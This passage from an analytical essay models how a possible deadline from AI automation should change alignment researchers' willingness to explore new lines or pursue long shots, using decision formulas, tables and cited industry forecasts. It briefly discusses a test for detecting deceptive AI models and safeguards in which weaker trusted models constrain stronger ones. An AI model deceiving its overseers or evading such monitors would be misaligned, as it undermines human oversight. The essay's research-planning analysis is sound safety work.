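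Ord reduces the value of slow work by the chance that transformative AI arrives before the work has an effect. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

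How much weight a scientist should give short AI timelines depends on his forecast. Jack Clark of Anthropic has estimated a 60 percent chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028. Anyone who accepts that estimate and thinks work loses its value at that point should expect a five-year project to keep less than 40 percent of its value. To be the better choice, the project would have to be more than two and a half times as good as one that produces results immediately. A doctorate could meet that standard for a student who has no skills to offer yet, but retraining probably would not for a postdoctoral researcher.

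Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, cited Clark's estimate in a May interview about his new career guide (Qureshi, 2026). He described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. A new graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage, so each should weigh career stage against the urgency of the risks.

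A senior official and a graduate could agree about the forecast and still be right to prepare for different dates. The official has authority now but may have left office before a longer timeline ends, while the graduate has almost none now but could have a great deal in fifteen years. Todd also thinks that people without an AI background can move into useful roles in policy, communications or operations within a couple of months. If so, a graduate who expects a short timeline has options besides rushing into research or studying for it.

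Ruth's position is closer to the official's. She can direct a team immediately, and if she retires in ten years, she will have no direct part in a 2045 scenario. By this reasoning, she should plan mainly for short timelines unless she considers them very unlikely. Tomas would reach the stage when biomedical scientists publish most, 21 to 25 years into a career, in the late 2040s. He therefore needs to be much more confident in short timelines before he gives up preparation for later work, although he can already contribute something.

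### When to act and how much to risk

These sources are mostly about when to act. They seldom discuss how risky the work should be. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* comes closest by advising risk-averse people to choose a plan that achieves something in every timeline. But this advice addresses the risk of being wrong about when AGI will arrive, and a researcher could follow it while pursuing either long shots or safe projects.

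A commenter there does treat the question as one of exploring and exploiting, and applies the rule of exploring for the first 37 percent of the time available and then committing. If dangerous AI is 15 years away, the commenter would explore for five or six years. That falls to about three years if earlier work as a software engineer counts as time already spent exploring, and to less than one if a computer science degree counts too. Someone who expected only three years in total would explore for about 13 months.

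The 37 percent rule comes from a puzzle in which a searcher sees options one at a time, can't return to one she has passed over, and cares only about finding the very best. It is a crude guide for researchers, who can usually return to an earlier line of work and who benefit from a good one even if it isn't the best. The commenter's trouble deciding when the exploring began is a real problem, and it affects Tomas more than Ruth, because his doctorate may have taught him a great deal about where his talents lie, or only about one narrow subject.

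Advice about timing can turn into advice about risk. Forethought thinks detailed plans for using existing techniques are most valuable if timelines are short, and such work is usually predictable. Ord thinks long projects are most worthwhile when they aim at a very large payoff. Together, these views might suggest doing safe work if timelines are short and risky work if they are long.

But how long a project takes and how likely it is to fail are separate. Tomas and Ruth's deception test is a long shot that would take two years. A careful textbook on alignment methods is a safe project that might take five. Someone who expected automation in 2029 would have to drop the textbook first. The probability of each timeline does not settle the choice between the deception test and a safe two-year project, because both have the same chance of finishing in time. A deadline can still favor one of them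 by affecting option value, since it limits what a researcher can do with a success after the first two years.

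## Adding an AI deadline to the models

In the job-matching model, a deadline for alignment research works like an early retirement date. Suppose that human research will certainly stop affecting the outcome in four years. As in the earlier examples, a try takes two years and fully reveals how well a line of research suits the researcher, she can always return to her old line, and output counts equally until the deadline and not at all afterward. Tomas and Ruth then each have two tries left. The figures that follow from these assumptions illustrate how the model behaves and are not estimates for real researchers.

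### A deadline that everyone knows

D, the number of spreads worth giving up in the first try, is 0.28 for both researchers when they have two tries left. Without a deadline it was 1.05 for Tomas, who had fifteen tries, and 0.64 for Ruth, who had five. If the spread is three papers, each should now give up at most about 0.8 papers, the same as when Tomas considered only his four-year contract.

Inexperience still gives Tomas more reason to explore. Suppose his spread for a line of alignment research is three papers, while Ruth, who has worked on something similar, has a spread of 1.5. Over full careers, he should give up as many as 3.2 papers to try it and she should give up about 1. With the four-year deadline, the figures are 0.8 and 0.4. He should still accept twice as large a loss as she should, but the difference has shrunk from more than two papers to less than half a paper. If Ruth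 came from another field and knew as little about the line as he does, they should accept the same loss under the deadline.

Long shots that open up a continuing line of work lose even more of their value. The index of the twenty-token slot machine falls from 12.5 with fifteen pulls left to 7.1 with five and 3.6 with two. The machine still pays two tokens on average, so a gambler should give up at most 10.5 tokens to try it with fifteen pulls left, and at most 1.6 with two.

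A project with a single reward, such as the deception test if it leads to no further research, keeps its full value as long as companies have time to use the result. The deadline therefore weakens the case for exploring new research areas much more than the case for directly attempting one important problem.

Tomas's career may also continue after his alignment work has stopped mattering. If he still expects fifteen tries at ordinary research, giving up 3.2 papers to find a line that suits him makes sense for his own career, but the social payoff justifies giving up only 0.8. He might then explore more than is good for the world, whereas the usual worry is that young scientists explore too little. This is less likely if he expects AI systems to take over the ordinary research too.

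### A deadline that may not come

Few researchers are certain of any date. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the deadline comes in four years, and otherwise Tomas and Ruth have full careers. The average number of tries is then

Tomas: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 15 = 11.1

Ruth: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1

Using these averages in the formula in place of a known number of tries gives a D of about 0.94 for Tomas and 0.56 for Ruth. The average is the right number to use because a researcher gives up output once to try a new line, and benefits in every later try if the line proves better. Her expected benefit is therefore proportional to the average number of later tries, however that number varies. This is exact only under the assumptions already made. If the results were noisy or several lines were uncertain, the possible dates would matter as well as their average.

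| Chance of a four-year deadline | Average tries, Tomas | D, Tomas | Average tries, Ruth | D, Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 1.05 | 5 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 11.1 | 0.94 | 4.1 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 0.84 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 0.60 | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 2 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.28 |

As the deadline becomes more likely, D falls slowly until the deadline is nearly certain. Even if Tomas is 80 percent confident that he has four years, he should be almost as willing to explore as Ruth would be with no deadline. If he planned only for the most likely case, he would use a D of 0.28, less than half the right figure.

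These averages treat a paper as equally valuable in every timeline. A researcher with more leverage in the short one should give it more weight. If a paper does twice as much good there, a 30 percent chance counts as

(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7) = 46 percent

and D falls to 0.86 for Tomas and 0.51 for Ruth. If a paper does five times as much good there, the short timeline counts as 68 percent, and the figures are 0.72 and 0.43.

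Leverage may differ between Ruth and Tomas. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of 2027 and 2035, that Ruth's work does twice as much good in the short timeline as in the long one, and Tomas's only 0.3 times as much. His 30 percent probability of the short timeline then counts as 11 percent, and D is 1.01 for him and 0.51 for her. The gap between these values is wider than with no deadline, because she should plan mostly for the next few years and he should plan mostly for a long career.

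The deadline may also arrive before a two-year try is over. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Suppose there is an even chance that the deadline comes after one year, and that an interrupted try on a new line yields nothing, while a known line that produces six papers per try has already yielded three. The most Tomas should give up to try a new line with a spread of three then falls from 3.2 papers to 2.3. The limit falls further for a veteran with the same known line and five tries left, from 1.9 papers to 0.6, because she has fewer later tries in which to make up the loss. Both could reduce the loss from an interruption by choosing projects that produce something usable along the way.

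### Tries, not years

The formula measures time in tries, so a researcher who learns faster can fit more exploration into the same four years. If each try took three months, she would have sixteen before the deadline, and D would be about 1.08, slightly higher than for Tomas with thirty years of two-year tries.

A D of 1.08 means that she should be willing to try a line that looks just as unpromising as one he would try, but not that she should give up as many papers to do so. If the spread is three papers over two years, it is 0.375 papers over three months, so she should give up at most about 0.4 papers (1.08 × 0.375) per try. She can make many mistakes because she loses few papers with each one.

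A try is shorter in this sense only if the research itself yields a clear answer sooner; stopping early is not enough. Suppose the noise in a two-year try is as large as the spread and shrinks with the square root of the time spent. Three months of the same work would then have noise almost three times as large as the spread, and if she had to decide after one such look, D would be about 0.36 instead of 1.08.

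AI agents might make that possible, and in November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of their effect on its own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Between August and mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone.

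A generous estimate assumes that a two-year project consists entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks and that neither the agents' work nor checking it takes any time. Each try would then take about 18 months at March's success rate and 13 months at October's. A 13-month try allows 3.7 tries in four years, which gives a D of about 0.52 if partial tries count proportionally, nearly twice the original 0.28. For a try to take three months, agents would have to remove seven-eighths of the work.

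METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled gives another rough guide. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If alignment projects sped up by the same factor, which is a large assumption, the results would be as follows.

| Speedup | Length of a try | Tries in four years | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 2 | 0.28 |
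| 1.3 times | 18 months | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 4 | 0.55 |
| 3 times | 8 months | 6 | 0.71 |
| 8 times | 3 months | 16 | 1.08 |

The evidence that whole projects are getting this much shorter is mixed. In its September report, OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot. In November, the forum user Grendel1209 (2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*) interpreted OpenAI's new charts as showing that researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July, while experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. If this reading is right, the extra agent work has not led to many more experiments. One possible reason is limited computing power, which OpenAI said in September may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments could also have become larger or better chosen, in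 which case their number would be a poor measure of how fast researchers learn.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but also that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that agents are much less capable in real research than on benchmarks. He finds that the task length forecasters infer from benchmark scores is 33 times the length that agents complete 80 percent of the time at OpenAI, and 41 times the length at Google. This gap is a reason to rely on measurements of actual research when estimating how long a try takes.

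A try also includes deciding what to attempt and judging whether it worked, and agents have made less progress on those steps. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning was still a tiny part of what its agents produced. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. The same account explains that developers can train models most easily on tasks with an automatic check, such as code and mathematics, and less easily where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The deception test is one of the harder tasks to train models on, because checking it requires knowing independently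 when a model is deceiving someone, which is the problem the test is meant to solve.

Agents can also let one person pursue several lines of research at once, even if each try takes as long as before. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If Tomas divides his next two years among three equally promising and unrelated lines, agents let him learn his fit with each, and he then spends the last two years on the best, his D rises from 0.28 to about 0.50. That would be a large gain for someone with no time to explore again, but it depends on whether a person can judge three projects as well as one.

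It also depends on money. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. Asked to imagine the choice, the median researcher there would give up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep the best agents. If agents are worth that much, a funder could now buy Tomas some of what Ruth gets from her team. On an ordinary fixed-term post he would probably have neither a team nor that much use of agents.

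### Urgency and the choice between two people

A deadline also makes some research more valuable, which affects who should take a long shot if only one person can. In the earlier example, success was worth 100 papers. The senior researcher had a 6 percent chance of success and would give up five papers to try, while the junior researcher had a 3 percent chance and would give up one. The junior researcher therefore had the larger expected net gain, two papers compared with one.

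If urgency doubles only the value of a successful long shot, she should take it, because her net gain is then 7 papers and his is 5. But a deadline can also make ordinary alignment work more urgent. If a paper that improves an existing safety method also doubles in value, both net gains are double their original values, 2 for her and 4 for him, so he should take the long shot.

| Assumption | Senior researcher's net gain | Junior researcher's net gain |
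|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 2 |
| Success worth twice as much | 7 | 5 |
| Success and ordinary work both worth twice as much | 2 | 4 |
| Success worth twice as much, ordinary work three times | −3 | 3 |
| Junior researcher's chance halved by training time | 1 | 0.5 |
| Even chance that the deadline interrupts the project halfway | −0.75 | 0.75 |

Urgency therefore favors senior researchers only if it raises the value of a breakthrough by more than it raises the value of the work they would otherwise do. A short timeline could easily have the opposite effect, because companies can quickly use improvements to existing methods but may not have time to test and adopt a breakthrough made in the last year. In the fourth row, where ordinary work gains more value, taking Ruth away from it would be a clear loss.

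The last row assumes that an interrupted long shot yields nothing and that ordinary papers appear steadily, so half of them come out before the deadline. The long shot therefore loses half its expected value, while ordinary work loses only a quarter. The long shot is still worthwhile for the junior researcher, who gives up little to pursue it, but no longer for the senior one.

A deadline hurts newcomers most directly because they need time to train. Suppose a junior researcher needs the first of the two years to learn the methods, and that this halves his chance of success from 3 percent to 1.5. His net gain falls to 0.5 papers, and the senior researcher, with a net gain of 1, becomes the better choice. In a long career the junior researcher could train for a year and then start the project with the full 3 percent chance, but with a deadline he cannot make up the year. This penalty applies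 to newcomers to alignment of any age, including a professor from another field. It would not apply to Tomas if his doctorate had already taught him the methods.

The deadline also reduces the value of the skills the junior researcher gains from the project. Without the deadline, a lasting skill that adds a tenth of a paper a year was worth three papers to him and one to the senior researcher. If the project takes two of the remaining four years, the skill is worth 0.2 papers to each of them. Counting skills had widened his lead over her from one paper to three, and the deadline reduces it to one again.

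### When one success is enough

So far, the calculations have added up the value of everything researchers produce. Some people think about alignment differently: the field needs one adequate solution by the deadline, a second one would add little, and a thousand good papers that fall short would not help. On this view a funder should maximize the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If n attempts each have a chance p of success, and they succeed or fail independently, that chance is

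1 − (1 − p)^n

Twenty attempts like the deception test, each with a 5 percent chance of success, would give a 64 percent chance of at least one success. Forty would give 87 percent. In both cases, a funder who judged researchers one by one would see mostly failures.

This result depends mostly on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that they all assume deception leaves a recognizable trace in a model's internal computations, so they all fail if that assumption is wrong. If there is a 25 percent chance that it is right, and each attempt then has a 20 percent chance of success, each still has a 5 percent chance overall.

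| Attempts | Independent | Shared assumption, 50% likely to be right | Shared assumption, 25% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 17% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 25% |
| 40 | 87% | 49% | 25% |

The average number of successes is the same in every column, so a funder who cared only about that average would have no reason to prefer one. But when attempts share an assumption, several succeed if it is right and none succeed if it is wrong. The chance of at least one success therefore can't exceed the chance that the assumption is correct, however many attempts are made.

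A second round of attempts helps because researchers can learn from the first. If twenty people have four years, they can spend the first two on an approach that is 25 percent likely to be sound. If they all fail, the approach is almost certainly wrong, and they can spend the last two years on a different approach with the same odds. This gives them a 43 percent chance of success overall, compared with 25 percent under a two-year deadline. Their chance rises to 64 percent if they work in two groups of ten and each group tries a new approach in each round, for four approaches in total.

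Under this objective ordinary papers no longer count, so Ruth gives up nothing by taking the long shot, and if she and Tomas would work on the same idea, her better odds make her the better choice. But a person adds only the chance of succeeding when everyone else has failed. Suppose twenty people are already working on an approach with a 25 percent chance of being right. A senior researcher who joins them with a 6 percent chance of success raises the chance of at least one success by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A junior researcher with a 3 percent chance on an unrelated approach raises it by about 2.3 points, more than thirty times as much.

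That favors newcomers only if they bring different ideas. They may, since they have less invested in existing approaches, but they may also adopt their supervisors' assumptions. The largest study of aging scientists suggests this, having found that senior colleagues steered younger authors toward older references. A senior researcher who changes direction can be as independent as any newcomer. In alignment, the people changing direction include experienced staff at AI companies. At OpenAI, the amount of work the company classified as safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, partly because existing staff moved into it after a security incident in July.

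One success is probably not enough, because someone still has to test the solution, build it into a company's training process and show that it works on the next model. OpenAI's September report makes a similar point about research in general, that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. Suppose twenty people attempt long shots, each with an independent 5 percent chance of success, and there is an even chance that a successful solution is adopted in time. The chance that a solution is used is then 32 percent. If two of the twenty worked on adoption instead and raised the chance of adoption to 60 percent, the overall chance would be 36 percent. When adoption matters, the model must again count the value of ordinary work and the loss from taking Ruth away from it.

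The objective also assumes that existing methods will not be adequate. A field that must reach a fixed standard is like the job candidate who must clear a bar. Long shots are its best hope if safe work will probably fall short, but they only add danger if safe work will probably succeed. Informed people disagree about whether safe work will be enough. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI system that can replace their researchers. OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely to full automation of AI research.

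Forethought gives a reason for more optimism if timelines are short. Today's models gain a detailed understanding of human values from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to train to act on those values. But Forethought also expects that the best safeguards will use weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones, and that these safeguards will work less well if capabilities rise quickly. Someone who finds the optimistic point convincing should put more weight on steadily improving current methods, while someone more worried about speed should favor more long shots.

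A field can also fall short by a little or a lot. If each improvement lowers the risk of disaster somewhat, a partial solution has value, and adding up results is closer to the right objective than counting only complete successes. The choice of objective can matter as much as the length of the deadline, and forecasts of AI progress do not determine which objective is right.

### Which inputs are known

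The answer for any particular project depends on several inputs. Most of them can favor either researcher.

| Input | Favors the newcomer | Favors the established researcher | Evidence for alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the deadline | Many tries remain | Few remain, and training uses up much of the time | Forecasts from 2027 to many decades |
| Length of a try | Short, so there is time to train and explore | Long, so only people who are ready can finish | Task data from AI companies, but not for whole projects |
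| Uncertainty about fit | Much greater for the newcomer | Similar, as when both are new to the topic | Unmeasured |
| Chance of success | Similar for both | Much higher with experience | Unmeasured |
| Ordinary work given up | Much less for the newcomer | Similar, or her team continues without her | Papers can be counted, but not their value by the deadline |
| Value of success compared with ordinary work | Moderate | Very large | Unmeasured |
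| Overlap with other attempts | The newcomer's idea is different | The established researcher's idea is different | Unmeasured |
| Damage from a failure | A funder protects the newcomer's job | Nobody does | Evidence from NIH and European grants, not from alignment |

A funder could easily collect some of the missing numbers without waiting for a breakthrough. It could record how long newcomers take to produce their first useful result, how often researchers abandon a line of research within a few months, and which assumptions each project shares with the others.

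The chances of success are the most important missing inputs, and they are much harder to measure. A funder would need records of about 750 long-shot projects by junior researchers and 750 by senior ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 3 and 6 percent at the usual standard of statistical significance. If each project took two years, the funder would have to start all 1,500 at once to get the answer with two years left to act before a four-year deadline.
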